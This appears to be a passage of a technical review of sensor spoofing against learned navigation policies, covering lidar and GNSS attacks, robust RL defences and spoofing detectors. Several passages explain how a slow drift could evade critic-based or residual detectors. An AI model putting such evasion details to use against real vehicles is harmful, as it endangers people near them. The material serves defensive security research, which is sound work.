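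This second stage uses two penalties. An *invariance* penalty grows when the policy chooses different actions for the true and the false observation. An *anchoring* penalty grows when its actions on true observations depart from those of the frozen policy. With only the invariance penalty, the drones came too close to each other even without an attack. A policy that always takes the same action would incur no invariance penalty, which may be why the anchoring penalty is also needed. The anchoring penalty alone preserved ordinary flying but failed when more than about half of the observations were false.

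The defended policy had almost no near-collisions with 35 per cent of observations corrupted. The undefended policy had almost none up to about 25 per cent, so the defence added about 10 percentage points of tolerance. The difference is larger under heavier corruption. With 95 per cent of observations corrupted, the undefended policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the defended one about 5.

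Zongo and colleagues point out that they compared their method only with an undefended policy. Simply adding random errors during training might have given some of the same benefit.

Their drones also have an easier task in one respect than the arena's vehicle, because each drone follows a fixed route and can only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. A false position therefore cannot steer it off the route, whereas the ground vehicle steers by the data the attacker falsifies. A near-collision for the drones means coming within 100 metres of another aircraft, while the ground vehicle has 1.5 metres of clearance in the gap.

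### Inferring the attack from recent data

ARMOR, the defence by Dash and colleagues, gives the policy a cleaned-up summary of the drone's state instead of the sensor readings. Training has two stages:

1. A *teacher encoder* receives the sensor data together with facts that only the simulator has: which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. It compresses all this into 20 numbers, with an estimate of their uncertainty. The policy learns to fly from this summary.
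2. A *student encoder* receives only the last 200 time steps of data from the drone's own sensors. It learns to reproduce the teacher's summary and the actions that the policy would take from it.

On the drone, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays the same. The method can work because an attack on one sensor leaves inconsistencies in the combined sensor history. For example, GPS might show a sideways shift while the measured velocity points straight ahead. A ground vehicle could add wheel measurements to that history, although wheel slip would make them less reliable. An attacker who also falsified the velocity would remove some of the inconsistency.

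Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR on a simulated four-rotor drone with two other methods. One is robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the form of adversarial training described earlier. The other, a hybrid recovery policy, switches between a learned controller and a conventional stabilising one. The table gives their results for GPS attacks:

| Test | Measure | Hybrid recovery | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
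|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 1 to 20 m | Success | 40% | 82% | 87% |
| | Average deviation | 6.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Gradual ramps and steps | Success | 58.5% | 63.2% | 80.7% |
| | Crashes | 22% | 18.4% | 0% |
| | Average deviation | 9.1 m | 7.4 m | 3.2 m |
| GPS attack after training only on gyroscope attacks | Success | Not tested | 5% | 70% |

ARMOR beat adversarial training by only 5 points against the ordinary drift. Its advantage was much larger against gradual attacks and a type of attack it had not been trained on. It also needed about half as many training steps.

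The success rates include every mission in which the drone ends within 5 metres of its goal, which is a generous threshold. Under gradual attacks, ARMOR's average deviation was 3.2 metres, more than twice the clearance in the arena's gap and outside the arena's 1-metre arrival radius. With the same deviation, the ground vehicle could therefore fail often, even though the drone never crashed in this test.

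Part of ARMOR's benefit is also specific to flight. Dash and colleagues attacked five sensors, including the gyroscope, and false gyroscope data can make a drone tip over and fall. A slow wheeled vehicle on level ground stays upright without a controller, so the results for position and heading matter more for it than the average over all five sensors.

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies an attacker who bypasses the sensors, using access to the drone's memory to overwrite a command after the policy has issued it. With one command corrupted, ARMOR completed 50 per cent of missions and crashed in 36 per cent, while an undefended policy completed 40 per cent. The paper's own defence, a small network that corrects commands just before they reach the motors, completed 95 per cent, but its threat model excludes sensor attacks. A vehicle exposed to both kinds of attack would need protection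 for both the policy's inputs and its outputs.

*Robust motion planning for mobile robots* proposes ObsGAN-DRL, a related defence for ground robots. It uses a generative adversarial network to correct the reported positions of obstacles before a learned policy chooses the robot's action. In such a network, one part generates data and another learns to tell it from genuine data. The attacks it defends against can come through the robot's sensors or through messages from other robots.

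Falsifying the position of one obstacle differs from spoofing the vehicle's GNSS position. A false obstacle position changes the arrangement of the scene, and a network could learn to recognise an implausible arrangement. A false vehicle position shifts all mapped obstacles together, so a correction that relied only on their arrangement could not detect the spoofing.

### Adapting the policy in stages

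Panda and colleagues try to address a common weakness of adversarial training, which is that a policy may resist only the kind of attack it trained on. They start with a policy that has learned to withstand disturbances to its actions, then apply gradient attacks to its observations, raising the limit ε in small steps and adapting the critic at each stage.

The quantity that guides this adaptation is the *temporal-difference error*, the critic's surprise after one step:

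$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of the total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward that follows, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Training is meant to keep the distribution of these errors at each stage close to that of the previous stage. The algorithm measures the distance between two equal batches of errors by sorting both and averaging the differences between matching entries. Stronger attacks should then change the critic's estimates gradually, without erasing what it learned before. The whole adaptation took about 2.4 hours on one computer.

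The test attacks differed in kind from those used in training. With a constant position offset, the adapted policy reached its goal in 99 to 100 per cent of episodes at every traffic density. The best policy from existing robust training methods did so in 20 to 24 per cent. An ordinary policy with no robust training did better than several of the robust ones, though far worse than the adapted policy. Training against one kind of false data can therefore make a policy perform worse against another.

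Success here means reaching the goal within 500 steps. Panda and colleagues stress that a successful drone may still have had conflicts on the way. They did not use the offset attack in training, but it helped them choose the final policy. They compared policies from several stages, partly under a constant offset with eight moving obstacles, and kept the one from ε = 4.0.

In their other test, Panda and colleagues used a drift that starts when the drone approaches an obstacle and moves the reported position away from it, making the obstacle seem farther away than it is. Most policies still reached the goal. The adapted policy needed up to 22 per cent fewer steps than the best robust alternative and had the smallest difference between apparent and true clearance. They interpret this smaller difference as a more accurate internal picture of the risk. But the policy cannot correct the reported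 position, so a simpler explanation is that it spent less time near obstacles, where the attack is active.

They also derive a bound on the loss of reward under an unfamiliar attack. The bound depends on how much the temporal-difference errors under that attack differ from those in the last training stage. An engineer would have to know the errors under the real attack to use the bound, which limits its value for predicting how a physical vehicle would perform.

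### Detecting a drift from the critic's estimates

Other defences raise an alarm and leave the response to another system. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) monitors the critic's estimates during a simulated drone flight. If a false position takes the drone off course, the estimates should depart from their usual pattern.

Their detector keeps a probability for every possible *run length* $l$, the number of steps since the estimates last changed their behaviour. After each new estimate $q_t$, it updates these probabilities:

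$$P(l_t = l+1) \propto P(l_{t-1} = l)\,(1-H)\,p(q_t \mid l)$$

$$P(l_t = 0) \propto \sum_l P(l_{t-1} = l)\,H\,p(q_t \mid l)$$

$H$ is the assumed chance of a change at any step, and $p(q_t \mid l)$ measures how well a bell curve fitted to the current run predicts the new estimate. If the estimates continue as before, the long run remains the most probable. After a change, a short run soon predicts the new estimates better. The detector raises an alarm once the most probable run length falls to a set threshold.

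Panda and Guo's charts show that the detector was almost perfectly accurate in 20 test episodes, and more accurate than three other detectors. However, the attack was fairly easy to notice. Over 50 steps, it moved the reported position from the drone's true position to the origin of the coordinates, where it stayed wherever the drone flew. In the arena, 50 steps last 10 seconds. A vehicle at the centre would appear to travel 71 metres to the corner in that time, at more than three times its top speed, so comparing the reported movement with that of the wheels would reveal the attack without any critic.

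The arena would also make the critic's estimates harder to monitor. With its reward and γ = 0.99, the true value on an unobstructed route rises from about 4.3 at the start to 6.2 with 100 steps to go and 10 at arrival. More than half of this rise comes in the last 20 seconds of a run without an attack. A detector has to allow for the rise without missing an attack near the goal.

### Attackers who know the defence

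A demanding test holds the defence fixed and searches for the attack that damages it most. None of the four defences with results above was tested this way in the experiments described.

| Defence | Attack in the test | What a defence-aware test would add |
|---|---|---|
| Zongo and colleagues' robust policy | Gradient attack from the undefended policy's frozen critic | Gradients from the defended policy; errors that persist from step to step |
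| ARMOR | Preset drifts, ramps and steps | Drifts optimised against the student encoder |
| Panda and colleagues' adapted policy | Constant offset; drift away from nearby obstacles | False positions chosen for their effect on the adapted policy |
| Panda and Guo's detector | Drift towards a fixed point | Drifts that keep the critic's estimates normal |

Zongo and colleagues froze the critic during training to give the policy a stable set of weaknesses to learn from. But a defended policy has different weaknesses from an undefended one, so testing it with an attack on the old ones may underestimate the damage. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning lets the attacker learn alongside the policy, but in their comparison, Dash and colleagues tested the finished policy against the same preset attacks they used on ARMOR.

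The earlier bound on worst-case transfer holds only if the simulated attacker has every option that the physical attacker has. An attacker who knows the defence has options that preset attacks don't include, so a defence's success rate against preset attacks gives no lower limit on its performance against such an attacker.

The difference could be large for the critic-based detector. If the arena vehicle's reported position drifts forward along the route at 0.1 metres per second, its reported speed is 2.1 metres per second instead of 2, and it appears to reach its goal after 54 seconds rather than 57. The critic receives only this false position and the lidar readings, so on open ground its estimates rise much as they do on any successful run. The detector is therefore unlikely to raise an alarm, even though the vehicle stops more than 5 metres short of its goal.

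## Physical attacks on sensors and vehicles

The simulated attackers in the previous section change numbers already inside the computer. A physical attacker has to produce a signal that the sensor accepts, and the resulting error then has to pass through the vehicle's software and affect its steering. Researchers have spoofed lidars and satellite receivers many times, but they have rarely tested how an attack affects a vehicle that is driving itself. None of the physical experiments below used a ground vehicle with a learned navigation policy.

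### From a changed number to an accepted signal

A lidar measures the distance to a surface by timing the return of its own laser pulse. If light from an attacker's laser arrives while the lidar is waiting for that return, the lidar can register a point where nothing exists. The attacker needs a clear line of sight, and the light has to be strong enough when it arrives, which becomes harder with distance. If the vehicle is moving, the attacker also has to keep the beam on a small target.

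The timing of a lidar's pulses determines how much control an attacker has. Some lidars fire in a predictable rhythm, so an attacker can choose where false points appear and arrange them into a false wall. Newer models vary the timing at random, so false points land at distances the attacker cannot choose. The gradient attack described earlier requires a chosen change to each reading, so an attacker could not carry it out against these newer models.

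Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver can lock on to a stronger counterfeit signal. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, that environmental noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver often limit the attacker's precision to metres. In the arena's 4-metre gap, an error of one metre can determine whether the attack causes a collision.

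A false position also has to get past the state estimator. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, describe the usual design, a Kalman filter with a test for outliers. In one dimension, the filter predicts a position $x$ with error variance $P$ and receives a GNSS reading $z$ with error variance $R$. It accepts the reading if

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} \le 3.84$$

and then moves its estimate towards the reading by

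$$\frac{P}{P+R}\,(z-x)$$

Suppose the GNSS error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, as in the arena. The effect of one false reading depends on how certain the filter is of its own prediction:

| Standard deviation of the prediction | Largest jump accepted | Resulting shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1.0 m | 0.04 m |
| 1 m | 2.2 m | 1.75 m |

The attacker gains about 46 times as much from one reading in the second case, even with the same receiver and test. A simulation that feeds the false position straight to the policy leaves out this protection.

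### Lidar experiments

Three studies show how this field combines physical and simulated evidence. In *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (VehicleSec symposium, 2024), Fukunaga and Sugawara attacked a lidar on a small wheeled robot. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used ordinary mirrors against a car. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues attacked the software that calculates a vehicle's position from lidar scans.

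| Study | Physical part | Simulated part |
|---|---|---|
| Fukunaga and Sugawara | False points in the scans of a slow robot 5 m away and of a stationary lidar 5 to 40 m away | Effects on a car's map, position estimate and planned route |
| Yahia and colleagues | A cone missing from a stationary car's scans; a self-driving car stopping for a phantom object | A rear-end collision after such a stop |
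| Nagata and colleagues | False points in the scans of an indoor sensor rig, with positions calculated from the recordings | Attacks on outdoor recordings; a defence |

Fukunaga and Sugawara assumed a lidar with random timing, so their attacker could add points but not choose their distances. Indoors, they injected about 100 false points per scan while tracking the robot from 5 metres away. Their summary gives the robot's speed as 1 metre per second, but the description of the experiment gives about 0.1, a limit set by the laboratory's safety rules. Outdoors, with both the lidar and the laser standing still, the average number of false points at a distance of $r$ metres followed the curve

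$$N(r) = 66.7\,e^{-0.063\,r}$$

The number halves about every 11 metres, from 49 points at 5 metres to 5 points at 40 metres.

They then used these outdoor measurements to simulate an attack on a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second, over 100 times as fast as the robot. The robot's direction as seen from the laser changed by at most about 1 degree per second, while the simulated car's changed by about 25 degrees per second at the start of the mapping test. The physical experiment therefore does not show that the tracking would work on a car moving that fast.

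In the simulation, the attacker injected points while the car covered 5 metres, which takes just under half a second at that speed (the paper gives one second). The error kept growing after the attack ended. After another 125 metres, the car's position estimate was 5 metres too far to the right, and its planned route had turned 3 degrees towards the opposite lane. The car located itself by lidar alone, without GNSS or motion sensors. Fukunaga and Sugawara point out that even a simple tilt sensor could expose the attack, because the attack mainly distorts the slope of the road in the map. A ground vehicle with a full state estimator would be harder to mislead in this way.

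Mirrors avoid the problems of timing and power because they redirect the lidar's own pulses. Yahia and colleagues tested them on a Kia Soul running Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving cars. With the car standing still, a mirror made a 50-centimetre traffic cone 4 metres ahead disappear from the scans at every mirror angle they tried. The software marked the space as free, although it contained both the cone and the mirror. The test does not establish whether a moving car would hit the cone, because the reflection changes as the car moves and the cone might reappear in time for the car to avoid it.

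The physical evidence is more extensive for phantom objects. The car drove itself at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board, and in every successful attack it stopped for an object that did not exist. When the mirror surface was larger, the software classified the phantom as a car with 74 per cent confidence. The test speed, about 2.2 metres per second, is slightly above the arena vehicle's limit, so it is less of a drawback here than it would be for road traffic. However, all the tests took place in dry weather and used one family of lidars.

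The collisions happened only in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the car braked from more than 25 km/h to a stop in about a second and a following car hit it from behind. In the arena, where nothing follows the vehicle, a phantom on the route would be more likely to cause a timeout than a crash.

Nagata and colleagues attacked *scan matching*, in which software compares successive lidar scans and infers the vehicle's movement from how the surroundings appear to shift. Earlier attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, because elsewhere the many genuine walls and corners outweigh a few false points. Their attack adds false walls that move between scans, so the software attributes part of that movement to the vehicle. In simulated attacks on campus recordings, it caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for a false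 wall that stayed at a fixed distance.

In a physical test in a feature-rich indoor space, the attack's success rate was close to 100 per cent against all three localisation programs. Each rate comes from processing recorded sensor data 100 times with different random settings. The software failed reliably on those recordings, but this is weaker evidence than 100 separate attacks. No vehicle was steering by the false position, so the experiment could not produce a wrong turn or a collision. The attacker has to know the lidar's scan pattern, and Nagata and colleagues expect random timing to limit the attack.

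### False satellite positions

Satellite receivers on moving vehicles have repeatedly been spoofed outside the laboratory. Shen and colleagues cite demonstrations on drones, yachts and Tesla cars, and an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. These cases are weaker evidence that spoofing would work against a vehicle that compares GNSS with lidar and motion sensors.

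Shen and colleagues studied such a vehicle using the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that already provided taxi services in China. They added false offsets to the GNSS positions in sensor data recorded on real drives. They transmitted no spoofing signal and assumed that the attacker could follow the victim, track it accurately and control the position its receiver reported.

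On a real-world recording, the combination of sensors resisted most attacks. When the researchers searched for the largest error an attacker could cause, 71 per cent of the errors they found were below 50 centimetres. The car would have to be more than 90 centimetres off course to leave the road, and 2.4 metres to enter the opposite lane.

However, a few attacks caused errors of more than 2 metres, and in all of these the error grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues call this a *take-over effect*. It begins when sensor noise or inaccurate calculations make the filter's estimate more uncertain, as in the second row of the filter example. The false GNSS reading then pulls the estimate so far from the truth that the filter rejects the correct lidar position as an outlier, which leaves nothing to correct the estimate.

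These moments are unpredictable, but an attacker can wait for one. Across six recorded drives, with attacks lasting up to two minutes, the best attack settings moved the estimate off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts on every recording, and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3 per cent. Success took less than 35 seconds on average. When a separate procedure chose the settings beforehand, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 per cent respectively. These rates are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

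A recording is a limited test because the recorded car cannot respond to its false position. A live car would steer, which would change its later sensor readings. In separate evaluations, Shen and colleagues found that this effect and inaccurate spoofing each changed the success rates by less than 4 per cent. This supports the method, but the result is still a calculation for one main localisation system, made without a receiver, an antenna or a moving car.

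A run along the arena's direct route lasts less than half of those two minutes, so there are fewer moments when the filter's estimate is uncertain. A defended vehicle could pass hundreds of arena episodes without meeting the conditions for a take-over.

### Where an error dies out

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and traced how sensor errors travel through a vehicle's software. For each attack, they drew a graph with the errors as points and the conditions for passing from one error to the next as links. An attack harms the vehicle only if every link on its path holds. The main places where an error can stop are:

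| Stage | Condition for the error to continue |
|---|---|
| Combining sensors | The false data outweigh the data from the other sensors |
| Tracking objects over time | The error persists over several scans |
| Predicting movement | The false object appears to move, and the software makes a prediction for it |
| Planning a route | The object is close to the vehicle's path or seems about to enter it |

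A false vehicle created by lidar spoofing illustrates the last two conditions. To cause hard braking directly, it has to appear close to the victim, and spoofing objects within 5 metres is difficult against modern lidars. A false vehicle farther away can also cause hard braking if it appears to move and the prediction software forecasts that it will cross the victim's path, but it has to stay consistent from scan to scan.

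Small design choices can also block an attack. One published attack makes a parked car appear to move, but Baidu Apollo smooths the paths of detected objects and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. An attack that works on the prediction network alone can therefore fail on the complete system. Researchers had evaluated only 4 of the 59 object-detection and localisation attacks in the survey with several sensors combined.

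Position errors can affect more of the system, because object detection, prediction and planning all rely on the vehicle's estimate of where it is. In a test on recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues added an error of less than 1 metre to a vehicle's position, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the first. The test was a single example and did not include a planner or a physical car.

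The survey excludes systems in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, so it does not cover the arena's policy. That policy has no separate tracker to discard brief errors, so a phantom in a single lidar scan reaches it at once. The immediate effect is small, because a policy without memory acts on correct data again at the next scan, 0.2 seconds later. Memory helped with delays and dead ends in the earlier studies, but it could also prolong the effect of a brief attack, because a policy that receives several past scans may keep responding to the phantom.

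### Two directions of error

A simulation overstates the danger of an attack when it lets the attacker make changes that no real signal can make. Fukunaga and Sugawara first simulated their laser attack without any loss over distance, and even the shortest attack, over 5 metres of road, turned a 5-degree downhill slope into an uphill one on the car's map. When they added the loss they had measured outdoors, the same attack made the road look mostly flat, and only longer attacks turned it clearly uphill.

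Simulation instead understates the danger when physical sensors fail in ways that the simulator does not model. In the arena, a mirror would count as an ordinary obstacle and the policy would steer around it, so a test there would have shown no danger. On the physical car, both the mirror and the cone behind it were missing from the obstacle map.

Yahia and colleagues had to add mirror reflections to CARLA. They drove past mirrors outdoors, measured how many false points appeared and where, and fitted formulas to the results. The formula for the number of false points explained about 85 per cent of the variation. The formulas describe only phantom objects, so the simulator still could not reproduce the disappearing cone. The measurements also came from one site and one type of lidar, so the simulated collisions are extrapolated from a small set of data.

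Both errors appeared in the *SLAMSpoof* experiments mentioned at the start, so a designer cannot correct simulated attack results with a single safety factor.

Underestimating a physical attacker in simulation is a more serious error than overestimating one. Training against an exaggerated attacker may make the vehicle overcautious, but leaving out a physical option such as a mirror invalidates the earlier bound on worst-case transfer. Removing implausible attacks from a simulator is therefore safe only if the remaining ones still include everything a physical attacker can do.

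### Attack policies learned in simulation

Attackers can also use reinforcement learning. Han and Kim report in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion* that an attack policy trained in simulation redirected real drones in all seven test flights. With so few flights, the attack's true failure rate could still be as high as about 35 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). They inserted the false sensor readings through software rather than with a physical signal, and they describe their results as an upper bound on what such an attacker could do.

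The flights show that the domain gap is not a reliable defence. The differences between simulator and vehicle that make a navigation policy fail may not stop an attack policy, because it can observe the result of each false reading and adjust the next one.

The drone result may not hold for ground vehicles. A small unnoticed tilt pushes a drone sideways, but a ground vehicle's tyres resist sideways movement, and its wheel sensors provide another measurement of distance travelled. An attack policy for a ground vehicle would have to learn a different task, and its success would depend on wheel slip, lidar and the state estimator, none of which the drone flights tested.

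## Tests of spoofing defences on real signals and vehicles

A spoofing defence has to distinguish a false position from normal satellite receiver errors and wheel slip. Simulators often leave out both, so researchers also test detectors on recorded drives, radio recordings and, occasionally, moving vehicles. In most of these tests, researchers create the attack by changing stored data, without sending a false signal to the vehicle's antenna.

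### Four ways to stage an attack

The cheapest way to test a spoofing defence is to record a normal drive and add an offset to the recorded positions. The most realistic is to transmit a false signal to a moving vehicle and see where it goes. In between, engineers can replay a radio recording to a receiver, or generate a signal and feed it into the receiver by cable.

| Test | Physical part | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
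|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets added to recorded positions | The drive, including wheel slip and ordinary GNSS error | False alarms; how large an offset stands out | The receiver's reaction and the vehicle's response |
| Replayed radio recordings | The receiver's processing of the signal | Changes in signal strength, timing and phase | Attacks that are not in the recording; the vehicle's response |
| Signal fed in by cable | Receiver, state estimator and, if connected, the vehicle's controls | Whether a false position gets past the estimator and changes the steering | The antenna, reflections from buildings and the difficulty of reaching a moving target |
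| Authorised live transmission | The whole chain from antenna to wheels | The error on the ground under that attack | Other attackers and other sites |

A vehicle in a recorded drive cannot respond to its false position, a limit that also applied to Shen and colleagues' tests. A good simulation is more realistic than a recording in this one respect because it can include the vehicle's response, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do for a drone in *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation*.

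A cable test can also include this response if the signal generator tracks the vehicle's true position. This hardware-in-the-loop test still makes the attacker's job too easy, because the cable removes the difficulty of spoofing a moving target. According to *Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025), a moving target requires a more sophisticated attack, especially if the false signal has to take over smoothly from the genuine one.

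Researchers rarely transmit spoofing signals live, mainly for legal reasons. Aircraft, ships and phones near the test vehicle may also accept the false signal, so most countries prohibit transmission on satellite-navigation frequencies without a permit. Researchers need a shielded hall, a remote site or an organised event such as Jammertest in Norway. In laboratory tests and at Jammertest 2024, a detector with phone-grade inertial sensors correctly judged whether a signal was false 90 per cent of the time in the best case. This figure does not measure how well a vehicle drives when its signal is spoofed.

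Some live trials have tested attacks but not defences. Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022) mention in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* that Regulus Cyber spoofed a Tesla Model 3 in autopilot mode, causing it to slow suddenly and veer off the main road.

### Comparing the reported position with a prediction

Most detectors for ground vehicles compare GNSS with a prediction from the wheel and inertial sensors. The difference between the two positions is the *residual* $r$, here a vector with an east and a north component. As in the Kalman filter's outlier test described earlier, the detector scales it by its expected spread:

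$$q = r^{\top} S^{-1} r$$

$S$ is the covariance matrix of the residual and combines the uncertainty of the GNSS position with that of the prediction. If the residual's two components are independent and have the same variance, $q$ is the squared length of the residual divided by that variance.

When the errors follow a bell curve and $S$ is correct, $q$ has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. Without an attack, the probability that $q$ exceeds a threshold $T$ is $e^{-T/2}$. For a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, $T = -2\ln 0.01 = 9.21$, and the detector raises an alarm whenever $q$ is larger.

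Suppose the arena's GNSS position and the prediction each have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per axis. The variance of the residual is then 0.5 square metres per axis, so the alarm goes off at a difference of about 2.1 metres. If the prediction's standard deviation grows to 1 metre, as could happen in the take-over effect, the alarm threshold rises to 3.4 metres.

Odometry error is one limit on this detector. If the wheel odometry is off by 2 per cent, the predicted position is wrong by about 2 metres after 100 metres, and a false displacement of that size can go undetected. On the arena's 113-metre route the error reaches 2.3 metres, more than the clearance in the gap and more than twice the arrival radius. As in the wet-grass example, a forward drift can match this error, here at 4 centimetres per second, and restarting the comparison every few seconds doesn't help.

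False alarms are the other limit. With one independent test per second, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces 36 alarms an hour. On the direct route, which takes 57 seconds, about 44 per cent of runs without spoofing would have at least one. A threshold of 25.6 would reduce the rate to one false alarm in 100 hours, but it would raise the smallest displacement that triggers an immediate alarm from 2.1 to 3.6 metres. In practice, alarms would also cluster, because GNSS errors persist from one second to the next.

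A detector can become more sensitive by collecting evidence over time. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up how far each reading exceeds a normal allowance and resets to zero when the total would become negative. A small disagreement that persists eventually triggers the alarm, while brief errors fade out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use such a detector to compare GNSS with a position estimated from cameras and inertial sensors. They tested it against a drift of 0.5 metres per second, using 10 to 15 seconds of data, in which the position shifts by 5 to 7.5 metres. It detected more than 96 per cent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. An attacker who matched the arena vehicle's odometry error would shift the GNSS position at less than a tenth of that speed.

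### Where the test attacks came from

Published spoofing detectors differ in the data they use, and their tests differ in how the false position was introduced. Clements and colleagues at the University of Texas compare precise satellite measurements with inertial ones. In *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation*, a project of the University of Alabama and Clemson University, Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) predict how far a car travels each second and whether it turns. In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) add a front camera. In *Reinforcement Learning for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Noman Chowdhury, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) look for traces of spoofing in the satellite signal itself.

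| Detector | Data | How the attack entered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and colleagues | Recorded drives, from open sky to dense city | Added to the recorded satellite data | Worst-case attacks detected within 2 seconds |
| Rahman and colleagues | Live drive in a Toyota Camry | False coordinates written into the car's database | All 3 position shifts and all 6 wrong turns detected |
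| Aldeen and colleagues | Recorded drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama | Edited into the recorded coordinates | All 10 wrong turns and 20 false movements; 53 or 56 of 60 frozen positions |
| Noman Chowdhury and colleagues | TEXBAT radio recordings, stationary receiver | Present in the recorded signal | 88.1% of samples classified correctly |

None of these attacks was a live transmission to the vehicle under test.

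### How surroundings limit a precise detector

The Texas detector uses *carrier phase*. A receiver normally measures its distance from a satellite by the travel time of a code in the signal, but it can also track the radio wave that carries the code. On the main GPS frequency the wavelength is 19 centimetres, so the wave's phase reveals movements much smaller than the error in an ordinary GPS position. The estimator compares these movements with the inertial data and keeps a running score of how much they disagree. To keep the score low, an attacker would have to imitate the antenna's motion almost exactly, including its bounces on an uneven road.

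GPS World's *GNSS Spoofing Detection* describes a test in which the attack begins while the car waits at a traffic light. The false measurements are shifted in time by 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, which causes no position error while the car stands still but a gradually growing one as it pulls away. The result depended on the quality of the inertial sensor and on the alarm threshold, which has to be higher among tall buildings because they reflect the signals.

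| Inertial sensor | Threshold for low buildings | Threshold for tall buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial grade | All three attacks detected within 1 second | Smallest time shift missed |
| Consumer grade | All three attacks detected within 2 seconds | Only the largest time shift detected |

The consumer sensor did worse because the estimator gave less weight to its readings and more to the false satellite data. A claim that a defence detects spoofing within two seconds therefore means little unless it specifies the sensor and the surroundings.

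These attacks are hard to detect partly because they change the reported position so little. After ten seconds, the smallest shift had moved it by 0.5 metres and the largest by 2 metres. At the arena's top speed of 2 metres per second, a time shift of 0.15 seconds amounts to a position error of only 30 centimetres. To make the vehicle hit a box or miss its goal, an attacker needs an error that keeps growing, which gives the detector more evidence but also more odometry error to allow for.

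### A check on distance can miss a sideways drift

Rahman and colleagues came closer to a live attack than the other projects in the table. While the Camry was driving, they replaced the GNSS coordinates in its onboard database with points from a false route, and the detector had to respond in real time. In some attacks the reported position moved to a parallel street. In others it turned left where the car turned right, or the reverse. No receiver processed a counterfeit signal, and the false position did not steer the car.

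They claim an accuracy of 97.3 per cent in their abstract and summary, but the detector's results include other figures. It detected all three shifts and all the wrong turns, with a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 95 per cent for right turns and 96 per cent for left turns. Three attacks in each direction cannot produce a precision of 95 per cent, so these percentages must be based on individual readings rather than attacks. Nine attacks is also a small sample, whatever the exact accuracy.

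The speed input made the task easier because the researchers left it unchanged during the attacks. It came from a navigation unit that combines GNSS with inertial data, so a false radio signal could have affected the speed as well as the position, making the two agree more closely. The team notes that a speedometer could supply the speed instead.

The comparison can miss a slow sideways drift because it checks distance but not direction. A neural network predicts the distance between one position and the next, and the detector checks this against the distance between the two GNSS positions. *Prediction-Based GNSS Spoofing Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses the same quantity, with a threshold that reflects the GNSS error and the largest prediction error. At 11 metres per second, a sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second lengthens the apparent path by about 1 centimetre each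 second, while the largest prediction error of Rahman and colleagues' network was 6 centimetres. After ten seconds, the reported position would be 5 metres to one side. The separate check for turns would have to detect a change of direction of less than 3 degrees.

This matters because the project presents its detector as a defence against slow drifts. It compared satellite distances recorded on two branches of a junction to study how an attacker might construct such a drift, but its detection tests used parallel streets and wrong turns. A detector that compares positions accumulated over time in two dimensions would be better suited to slow drifts.

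Tests on recordings at least make it easy to vary the attacks. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) used five drives from the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which covers suburbs, city streets and motorways around San Francisco. The researchers added each type of attack five times per drive, with random sizes, durations and starting times. This variation makes it harder to tune a detector to one convenient example, but all the attacks still come from the researchers' own formula.

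Dasgupta, Ghosh and Rahman (2022) had already applied reinforcement learning to Honda driving data. Their learned agent uses in-vehicle sensors to decide whether the satellite position is false, but does not drive the car. The Honda recordings come from normal traffic, so the attack was added to the data here too.

### Detecting the wrong manoeuvre

Aldeen and colleagues' detector checks whether video and motion data agree with GNSS on how the car is moving, which is a coarser test than comparing two positions. A *vision-language model*, a network that processes images and text together, receives up to four seconds of video and a sentence stating how speed, acceleration and turning rate have changed. It classifies the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. The detector then determines which of these the GNSS positions show. For a turn, it examines eight video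 frames and raises an alarm if fewer than four match the GNSS direction.

The model, trained on drives in Tokyo, classified 95 per cent of manoeuvres correctly in Alabama, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. Without the video, accuracy was 82 to 86 per cent. This is evidence of transfer between places, but it doesn't test transfer from simulation, because both datasets came from physical cars.

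The spoofing test was easier than readers might expect. In the most common attack, GNSS reports a fixed position while the car keeps moving, which a simple comparison with the wheel speed would expose. The detector makes that comparison first, then uses the model to confirm the result. The two versions of the model confirmed 53 and 56 of the 60 cases. These counts come only from attacked clips, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

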